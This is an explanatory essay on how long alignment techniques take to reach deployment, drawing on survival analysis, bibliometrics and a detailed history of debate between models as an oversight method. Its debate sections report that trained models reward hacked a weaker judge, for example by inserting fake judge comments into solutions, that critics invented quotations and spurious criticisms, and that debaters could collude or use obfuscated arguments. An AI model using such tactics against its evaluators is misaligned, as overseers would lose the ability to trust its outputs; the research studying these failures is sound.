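# Dormant alignment techniques that came back, and what they do to estimates of adoption lag

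## What an adoption lag measures, and when a technique counts as dormant

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. Its adoption lag is the time from its first public proposal to its first documented use in a deployed frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The lag ends at frontier deployment, which means that a developer has released such a model and documented using the technique to train or run it.

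Some techniques are developed steadily from proposal to deployment, while others attract work at first, receive little for years and then come back. People describe three techniques as following the second pattern: debate between models, penalties that discourage an agent from causing side effects, and process supervision (feedback on the steps of a model's reasoning rather than only on its final answer). Such histories make a typical lag hard to estimate, because an analyst who recorded a technique as a failure while it was dormant has a wrong entry in the data once a developer uses it.

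### One record, and the case of human preferences

Each record in a lag dataset lists the technique, the date it was proposed, the date of its first frontier deployment (or a blank), and the date observation ended. A blank deployment date means only that nobody had documented a deployment by then.

Medical statisticians have long worked with similar records, which track the time from diagnosis to death or relapse rather than from proposal to deployment. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, advise researchers to state what the event is and when observation starts and ends. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a tutorial on patient registries, adds that researchers should define the risk set. For alignment techniques, the risk set at a given age is every technique that is under observation and has not yet been deployed at that age.

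Learning from human preferences makes a good ordinary case, because work on it never stopped and the people who developed it published most of the dates. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody has to write the rule that gives out the reward, and for a task such as scrambling an egg it is not clear how to write one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed in June of that year to learn the reward from people's choices. A person watches two video clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to score behaviour so that the clips people prefer get higher totals. Meanwhile the system trains to maximise the predicted reward, which produces new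 behaviour for people to compare. If R1 and R2 are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the predictor's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

With totals of 2 and 1, the estimate is 73%. Training adjusts the predictor until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The experiments covered Atari games and simulated robots, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human feedback. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

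Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019 and 2020, notably to train models that summarise text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI then extended it to instructions in general. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked its outputs. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to tune the language model to score well on it. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 model about 85% of the time.

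On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that InstructGPT models were now the default language models in its API, the interface outside programmers use to access its models. OpenAI wrote that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. About 4.6 years passed between June 2017 and January 2022.

Both ends of that interval are debatable. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that others had considered the basic approach before. Akrour and co-workers had learned rewards from preferences in 2012 and 2014, on small problems with hand-coded features. Wilson and co-workers had done something similar in 2012, using simulated rather than human feedback. Counting from 2012 gives a lag of between nine and ten years, about twice the figure above. The case for counting from 2017 is that Christiano and colleagues scaled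 the approach up to deep neural networks and much harder tasks, and that OpenAI traces its own method to that work.

The end date depends on how closely the deployed method has to match the proposed one. OpenAI began offering early InstructGPT models in beta in January 2021, but it had trained them only on human demonstrations. In a footnote to its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI said it had trained the models in the API with a "similar but slightly different" method, which it would describe later. Many readers missed the footnote. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrected its author's earlier assumption that reinforcement learning had produced these models. According to OpenAI's later description, relayed in a comment on the post, the company had fine-tuned text-davinci-002, one of the InstructGPT models in the API, on human-written demonstrations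 and on model outputs that labelers had scored 7 out of 7. It used reinforcement learning for the next model, text-davinci-003. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning from human feedback for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

| Event taken as first deployment | Date | Lag from June 2017 | Human input to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta version of InstructGPT | January 2021 | 3.6 years | Demonstrations only |
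| InstructGPT as API default | January 2022 | 4.6 years | Demonstrations and highly rated outputs |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 5.5 years | Demonstrations and comparisons, with a reward model |

The beta version doesn't count as adoption under any definition, since nobody's preferences went into it. Which of the other two counts depends on the coding rule. A broad rule accepts any deployed method that serves the original aim, which dates adoption to January 2022. A narrow rule accepts only the original mechanism, a learned reward that the model then trains against, which dates it to November. The narrow rule still leaves some doubt, because a commenter on the LessWrong post reports that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, some of which may have been trained with reinforcement learning.

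Clark and colleagues recommend choosing an end-point that nobody can misclassify, which is why they regard death from any cause as more robust than death from one disease. Alignment data have no such end-point, because somebody always has to judge whether the deployed method is the proposed one. In the best-documented case, that judgement changes the measured lag by ten months.

### When the deployment date is blank

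Assistance games are an example of a technique with no clear deployment date. Hadfield-Menell and co-workers proposed them in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot both aim to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does. No frontier developer appears to have documented training a model as a player in such a game. If observation ends in October 2026 with no deployment recorded, the lag is at least ten years. It could be eleven years or thirty, or deployment may never happen.

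Statisticians call such a record right-censored. The event had not happened when observation ended, so only a minimum time to the event is known. The name comes from drawing time from left to right, which places the event somewhere beyond the right-hand edge of the record. In one study that Clark and colleagues use as an example, 550 of 825 women with ovarian cancer had died by the end of follow-up in December 2000. For the other 275, the researchers knew only how long each woman had survived so far.

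The standard way to handle censored records is a survival curve, which estimates the share of techniques still undeployed at each age and counts an unfinished record for as long as observation lasted. Simple averages mishandle these records. Suppose a dataset contains human preferences, deployed after 4.6 years, and assistance games, still undeployed after ten. Dropping the unfinished record gives an average lag of 4.6 years, which leaves out the longer wait. Treating assistance games as deployed at ten years gives an average of 7.3, which is too low if deployment comes later and has no clear meaning if it never comes.

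The coding rule also affects the record for assistance games. Christiano and colleagues remark that their method could be seen as an instance of the assistance-game framework in which the human can act only by stating preferences. Under a generous version of broad coding, assistance games therefore reached deployment in January 2022, after five to six years, and the record is not censored.

Survival methods also assume that censoring is uninformative, meaning that subjects who drop out of observation are as likely to have the event later as subjects who stay in. This assumption fails in a drug trial when patients withdraw because the drug is making them ill. It would fail in a lag dataset if the analyst stopped following techniques once papers about them became rare, since those techniques are probably less likely to be adopted later than the rest. The analyst therefore has to follow every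 technique up to the same date, even when papers about it become rare.

### What planners want from lag estimates

People who fund or direct alignment research want to know whether work begun now can be in use before very capable AI systems arrive. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 essay on the Alignment Forum, asks whether the field will "be done in time" and answers "Very likely not". An estimate of adoption lag helps answer part of this question. Suppose very capable systems are six years away. If the typical lag is 4.6 years, a technique proposed within the next year can still reach a frontier model before then. If the lag is ten years, it cannot, and money would do more good spent on getting existing techniques into use than on inventing new ones.

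There appears to be no published dataset of adoption lags for alignment techniques and no published estimate of the typical lag, so any estimate has to start from a few cases dated by hand.

Medical researchers have tried to measure adoption lag for longer, with discouraging results. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers that measured delays between health research and its use. Few of the papers were comparable. Some measured from ethical approval, others from publication or the synthesis of a chemical, and they measured up to different events, such as a guideline, a marketing licence or another publication. Only one measured the delay until actual use in practice. Several groups had arrived at the often-repeated average of 17 years, but they had measured different parts of the process. One of them had added up studies of separate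 phases, and Morris and colleagues calculate that properly accounting for the range in one of those studies makes the total anything from 17 to 23 years.

The same review shows how much estimated returns on research can depend on the assumed lag. An earlier study had estimated the return on British cardiovascular research at 9% a year from health gains alone, assuming a 17-year lag. The return was 13% with a ten-year lag and 6% with a 25-year lag.

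Lags can also change with circumstances. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020) examines how a 17-year lag might shrink to 17 months in an emergency. A planner who expects similar urgency around advanced AI has reason to discount lags from calmer years, though nobody can say by how much. Quick or wide adoption also doesn't show that a method works. Morris and colleagues cite the preventive use of lidocaine after heart attacks, which doctors continued for 25 years without evidence that it was effective.

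### Counting dormancy and revival

A technique is dormant when little new work on it appears for a stated period after an active start. This definition needs numbers to be useful. An analyst could count the papers each year whose main subject is the technique, or the teams that have published at least one such paper in the past two years. The analyst might then call a technique dormant if it had at least five papers in one of its first three years and then no more than one paper a year for three consecutive years. These thresholds are arbitrary, so the analyst should set them before looking at the cases. Otherwise, it is too easy to choose thresholds that make a favourite technique look like a comeback.

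Under a rule like this, learning from human preferences almost certainly never went dormant. The papers that introduced it and applied it to GPT-3 cite at least one earlier work on the approach for every year from 2011 to 2021, and they cite only some of the work that existed.

People use "stalled" more loosely than "dormant", for a technique that was proposed years ago and hasn't been deployed, whether or not work on it continues. A technique with twenty new papers a year and no deployment is stalled but not dormant.

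Revival is the return of activity after dormancy, and it can reach three levels. The lowest is new research papers, perhaps by people who had no part in the original work. The second is training a near-frontier model with the technique, which costs more and shows that someone with access to large models takes it seriously. The highest is frontier deployment, the only level that ends the adoption lag.

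A technique's lag to deployment does not get shorter when researchers return to it or use it in training, though these levels of adoption are often confused. If researchers proposed a technique in early 2016, left it alone from 2019 to 2023, wrote about it again in 2024 and used it to train a large unreleased model in 2025, its record in October 2026 is "more than ten years, not deployed". A technique of the same age that everybody abandoned in 2019 has the same record. The new activity may well raise the odds that the first technique is deployed soon.

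### Sleeping beauties and the beauty coefficient

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that goes unnoticed for a long time and then suddenly attracts many citations. *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) identified such papers by setting thresholds for the depth of the sleep, its length, and the number of citations in the four years after it. A deep sleep meant at most one citation a year on average. Among about a million articles published in 1988, van Raan found 41 that slept deeply for ten years and then drew between 21 and 30 citations in the next four, and seven more that drew over 30. The equation he fitted to his counts implies that doubling the length of the sleep cuts the number of sleeping beauties to about 15%, other things equal.

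Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, objected that such results depend on arbitrary thresholds. They proposed a single score, the beauty coefficient B, that anyone can compute for any paper. Write c(t) for the citations a paper receives in the year when its age is t, and m for its age in its best year. Draw a straight line from the paper's first-year citations up to that peak:

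L(t) = c(0) + [c(m) − c(0)] × t / m

The coefficient adds up how far the paper fell below the line in each year, divided by that year's citations (or by 1 if it had none):

B = sum, from t = 0 to t = m, of [L(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t))

Take a paper with yearly citations of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9.

| Age t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations c(t) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Line L(t) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
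| Shortfall divided by citations | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to 12. A paper with eight years at one citation before the jump to 9 scores 28, so a longer sleep raises the coefficient. A paper with yearly citations of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 9 scores only 3, because it was cited more often during its sleep. The method also dates the awakening to the age at which the citation curve lies farthest from the line. In the table that is age 3, just before the jump.

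Ke and colleagues computed B for about 22 million papers from the natural and social sciences. Most scored low, and the scores rose continuously, with no natural cutoff between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. A coefficient of about 33 put a paper in the top 1%, and the highest was 11,600, for a 1906 chemistry paper that awoke in 2002. Chance does not seem to explain the pattern. When the researchers reshuffled the citations among physics papers while keeping them in chronological order, the largest coefficient was 30, but one real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722. They concluded that delayed recognition "is not exceptional". They also found that the top sleeping beauties awoke mostly because of other fields. For about 80% of them, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline.

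This finding and van Raan's handful in a million disagree less than it seems, because how common sleeping beauties are depends on the threshold used to count them. Van Raan also described a continuous distribution, and he estimated that looser thresholds would yield 100 to 1,000 milder cases a year. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that the coefficient itself needs no parameters, but its user still has to pick the value above which a paper qualifies.

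The coefficient suits dormant alignment techniques poorly because they were active at first, whereas a sleeping beauty is obscure from the start. Suppose a technique's founding paper gets 1, 9, 1, 1 and 5 citations in successive years, a burst of interest followed by two quiet years and a partial return. Citations peak at age 1, where the sum stops, so B is zero. The coefficient detects a revival only if yearly citations exceed their earlier peak. Techniques from the 2010s are also too recent to show the gaps of fifty years or more found in physics and chemistry.

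Citations are also a poor guide to practical use. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated two coefficients for each of about 850,000 papers, one from citations in other papers and one from citations in patents. Their correlation was 0.09, close to none. Researchers can largely ignore a paper while inventors use it, or the reverse. The gap may be wider for alignment techniques, because developers do much of their work inside companies and publish it late or not at all. When OpenAI made InstructGPT its default in January 2022, the only public trace of how it had trained those models was the footnote about a slightly different method, which a count of papers or citations would have missed.

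A technique's name can also change, which makes keyword counts less reliable than citation counts, as long as later authors cite the original paper. Christiano and colleagues wrote of learning from "human preferences". By 2022 the usual term was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) the technique became best known through ChatGPT. An analyst who searched titles for "human preferences" would miss the InstructGPT paper, which has "human feedback" in its title.

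## Debate between models: from the 2018 proposal to training runs in 2026

Learning from human preferences works only if a person can tell which of two outputs is better. A long proof or a large computer program can look right and still contain a mistake that no reviewer spots. Debate is a way to train a model in such cases. A second model looks for the mistake, and a judge who might not have found it decides whether the criticism is correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (May 2018), eleven months after Christiano had helped introduce learning from human preferences.

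### The 2018 proposal

The simplest version has two debaters and one human judge:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true things.
5. Each debater's reward depends only on whether it wins.

The debaters are two copies of one model, which learns by self-play, as the program AlphaZero did in Go. The model plays both sides, and reinforcement learning makes the winning moves more likely. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. If the judge picks the first debater with probability p, the debaters' expected rewards are p and 1 − p. Subtracting ½ from each makes the sum zero without changing the incentives. People are too slow to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues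 suggested training a reward predictor on human verdicts to judge most of them. After training, the developer can use the model's opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

In one example from the 2018 proposal, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, without listing every consideration about either place.

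The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues called central. If that holds, honesty is the best strategy, and self-play might find it. They considered it an empirical question whether the claim holds for particular judges and tasks.

Their theoretical support came from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater supplies a piece of evidence x, H can settle any question of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which is the class NP. If an opponent then replies with y, the question becomes

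there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

A weak judge can settle a large question through debate, such as how many primes there are below a million. Alice states a total and how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts is also false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add the counts in each round and check that last number. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

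Irving and colleagues ran their one formal experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit, then took turns revealing pixels. The honest player beat all nine possible lies on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the two figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar could change its digit during the debate, the honest player's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

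The players in this experiment chose pixels by searching ahead through possible continuations of the game, with full access to the judge, and learned nothing from playing. The 2018 paper therefore proposed a training method but tested only the game. Most later studies did the same. Researchers had people or already trained language models argue, and measured whether the judge got more answers right. Such a test shows whether the judge would give sensible rewards at the start of training, but not what a model learns after thousands of attempts to win over that judge.

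Later in 2018, Leike and co-workers summarised the idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They asked whether the central claim holds outside easily checked facts, and whether human judges can be accurate when the debaters are better at persuasion and deception than the judges are. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) modelled the game formally.

### Obfuscated arguments

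*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates, many about physics problems, in which people played all the roles. Dishonest debaters won in several ways, and the researchers changed the rules in response. Some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To counter this, the researchers added cross-examination, which let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater. The copy did not know how the argument had continued, so it could not adjust its answers to fit.

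They found no remedy for the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge published number. A standard test shows that it has prime factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which, because anyone who could reliably tell could also factor the number. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the claims, almost every step the judge checks is correct.

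The honest debater's proof also has many steps, and the dishonest debater can say that one of them must be wrong without saying which. The two situations look much the same to the judge. Barnes and Christiano conceded that a judge might learn to recognise the factoring trick, but they could apparently build less obvious versions for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, assumes the claim, and repeats the process. After ten such independent claims, a debater defending a wrong answer has about a 99.9% chance of having assumed something false, but doesn't know which claim is false.

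The problem undermines the theoretical case from 2018, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can use random numbers. An argument would have to be short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to be wrong only if it had many flaws.

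Much of the later theory tries to get around this limit. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which an honest debater with limited computing power can beat an opponent with far more, but only on certain classes of problems. In 2025 the same researchers proposed prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine next and gains most where the estimator is most wrong. The estimator never has to say which step contains the error. The guarantee covers only stable arguments, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities do not overturn the main claim. These are much like the robust arguments Barnes and Christiano had described.

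*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) handles the same class of problems with a simpler protocol and a stronger guarantee, under which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. So the theory has recovered part of what seemed lost in 2020. Its guarantees still don't cover arguments that a single hidden error can invalidate.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate. The experiment used small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover barely changed from its starting point. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between what the game rewards and what current training methods can learn, and they say that scale alone does not explain it. Their evidence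 for this is weak. In the debate they print, the prover's subclaims wandered off topic and the estimator's guesses stayed near 50%, even though it had the passage in front of it. Because the models couldn't play the game, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the game rewards honesty.

### Finished models and hidden texts, 2022 to 2025

When language models eventually became good enough to argue, researchers needed questions that the judge could not answer alone. Many chose QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. If only the debaters can read the passage, a judge of ordinary ability can stand in for a person overseeing a much more capable machine.

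The first results were negative. In two papers from 2022, Parrish and co-workers had people write one-turn and two-turn debates about QuALITY passages, and the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and co-workers found that debate beat consultancy on the same questions. Consultancy is a baseline in which a single expert argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

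Michael and co-workers offered three explanations for why debate experiments gave null results in 2022 but a positive result in 2023, as Arnesen, Rein and Michael report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Judges in 2022 could read the passage briefly, whereas judges in 2023 never saw it. The 2023 debates also lasted until the judge chose to stop, and the judge could ask questions. The null results may therefore reflect short debates and a small gap in knowledge between debaters and judges. The positive result held for skilled human debaters but not when GPT-4 debated, and it was tested only with judges who had no strong opinions on the questions beforehand.

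In 2024, Khan and co-workers found that debates between language models improved judges' accuracy, again with the passage hidden from the judge. Accuracy rose as the debaters became stronger, and rose further when arguments were selected for persuasiveness. This supported the central claim, since greater persuasive skill could just as easily have helped the debater defending the wrong answer. But the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of it came from debaters quoting text the judge couldn't see. That is easier than exposing an error in an argument the judge has already read.

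Kenton and co-workers tested debate in 2024 with tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, and questions about images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A model that oversees a more capable one will often be in this position, with all the information but too little skill to use it.

Only a few researchers trained debaters. Radhakrishnan did so at Anthropic in 2023. In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael used self-play to train a model on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, with the story hidden from the judge, and the judge's accuracy improved. Their debaters had to defend the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had wanted debaters to choose their own answers, so that nobody would be "forced to lie". The 2018 method was supposed to produce better answers,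 but a model cannot learn to give them if the experimenter assigns its answers.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured how debate changes as models become more capable. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' success stayed flat. The researchers assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other, but models with a shared interest in fooling the judge might not.

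*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that Irving co-wrote, outlines how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. In the sketch, debate also needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and assurance that training explores enough of the possible strategies. Together these would give the model the right objective. Continued training during use would then keep its behaviour close enough to that objective, though only in settings where no single mistake is disastrous. UK AISI also said it would greatly expand research on debate, which it would have had little reason to do if the method were nearly ready for use.

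### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) returned to the case where the judge can see everything. A stronger model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a copy of it, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

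The gains appeared only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than just summarising them. In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In training, that would mean fewer rewards for faulty reasoning.

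In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems. It scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who always agrees does badly. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Full debate | Solution and critique | Solution and its defence | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
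| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
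| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

A single critique did about as well as a full debate, or slightly better, so further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable benefit. Debate's apparent advantage also depends on the baseline. In the mathematics test with gpt-oss, debate beat the one-sided defence by 0.746 to 0.682, but the judge did just as well (0.750) with only the solution. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and adding a critic only corrected for that. Debate clearly beat the bare solution in four of the eight rows.

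A commenter on the June post objected that this "doesn't sound like adversarial debate", because the critic is free to agree, and called the method a scaffolded grader. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their game was not adversarial. The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate. The team replied with plain accuracy figures, which showed gains of about 11 percentage points on both logic pairings and 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pairing on code.

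Their own analysis raises a bigger doubt. In that Qwen code pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They suspect the judge was mostly accepting the verdicts of a critic that classified better than it did. Such a judge is useful if the critic is honest, but a critic trained to win can exploit it.

### Training against a weaker judge

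Two groups tested this in 2026 by training debaters on mathematics problems. Wells and co-workers trained the open model Qwen3-30B with a weaker model as judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms that the judge believed.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their own results in August. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. With different prompts, the trained model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a short critique. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's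 final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The model learned from both roles.

The comparison method was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge gives the rewards. It used the same judge and no critic. Alice soon learned reward hacking, which means raising her reward by exploiting the judge's errors. She inserted comments written as if by the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

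With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it.

| Training signal | Runs | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 0.726 |
| Judge with debate | 4 | 0.747 |
| True answers | 1 | 0.773 |

Training on the true answers shows roughly how well a perfect judge would do. Using the unrounded figures, debate closed this share of the gap:

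(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) ≈ 45%.

A gain of two percentage points is small, and it rests on few runs. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they warn that this figure is too high because repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent. Debate's lasting accuracy is stronger evidence in its favor, because a developer can stop ordinary RLAIF at its peak only by knowing the true answers, which would make a judge unnecessary.

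Bob behaved well only under a word limit. In early runs without one, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. The main runs capped him at 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. They attribute the different outcome in Wells and colleagues' experiment partly to easier problems and to a cap on the model's private reasoning. But the early runs without a word limit failed in much the same way, so unrestrained critics learned to exploit the judge in both studies. Word limits also have a drawback, since a critic sometimes needs more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

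The debaters' instructions made little difference. The researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, but in training she learned to solve the problems. They told Bob to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack instead because that earned him more reward. In the 2018 proposal, both debaters could give the same answer, whereas in this game Bob gives up reward if he agrees with Alice when she is correct.

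In another test, the researchers stopped Alice from learning and rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Bob learned slowly, although a separate run showed that the same model could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. Identifying the right answer was apparently easier than persuading this judge to accept it, which is evidence against the central claim for judges of this kind.

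With an even weaker judge, Bob, the critic, routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice rebut him then improved both the judge's verdicts and Alice's own accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but their critic had not been trained to deceive. Rebuttals may help only once a critic has learned to deceive.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs to be trained. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, and concluded that training Bob, the critic, alongside Alice was essential. In 2026, Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the best. They found that critiques raised accuracy but that optimising the critic added little. If they are right, a developer could get most of the benefit from a critic that hasn't been optimised, without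 the expense and instability of self-play.

All the successful training runs in 2026 used mathematics, where checkable answers make it possible to measure reward hacking. But debate matters most where no such answers exist, such as in research plans or questions of value. In those cases, a judge has fewer ways to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. The experiments also left obfuscated arguments largely untested, because the judge could read each solution in full.

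### People and models as judges

Human judges may respond to debate differently from model judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) examines the role of prior opinions, a question Michael and co-workers had left open. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

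Human judges chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Consultancy did not help them (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate improved accuracy only modestly, since judges choosing between two statements still got more than four in ten wrong afterwards. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their test of that rise had a p-value of 1.0, which is no evidence of an effect.

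Debate had mixed effects on model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance (p = 0.068). Models that start at 85% have less room to improve than people who start at 41%, but this can't fully explain the models' smaller gains. The researchers also gave models false beliefs to start from, and most settings still brought no comparable gain.

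The result seems at odds with the Google DeepMind experiment, in which a weaker model was a useful judge. The tasks may explain the difference, since a judge can redo a step of algebra but can't work out from an argument whether an aircraft existed. Training may also matter, because Carro and colleagues tested only finished models.

The debaters in these 2026 experiments also wrote largely in free form, without the structured rounds introduced by Barnes and Christiano, who had found that free text gives a dishonest debater many more tactics, including ambiguity and distraction. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov et al., 2026) is a journal paper on the limits of this format.

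### Whether debate was ever dormant

Under the example rule, a technique is dormant if it had at least five papers in an early year, then three consecutive years with at most one each. The works discussed here that are mainly about debate are distributed by year as follows.

| Year | Works mainly about debate | Language-model debaters trained |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | No |
| 2019 | *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* | No |
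| 2020 | Barnes and Christiano | No |
| 2021 | None | No |
| 2022 | Parrish and co-workers (two papers) | No |
| 2023 | Michael and co-workers; Brown-Cohen and co-workers; Radhakrishnan | Yes |
| 2024 | Khan and co-workers; Kenton and co-workers; Arnesen and co-workers | Yes |
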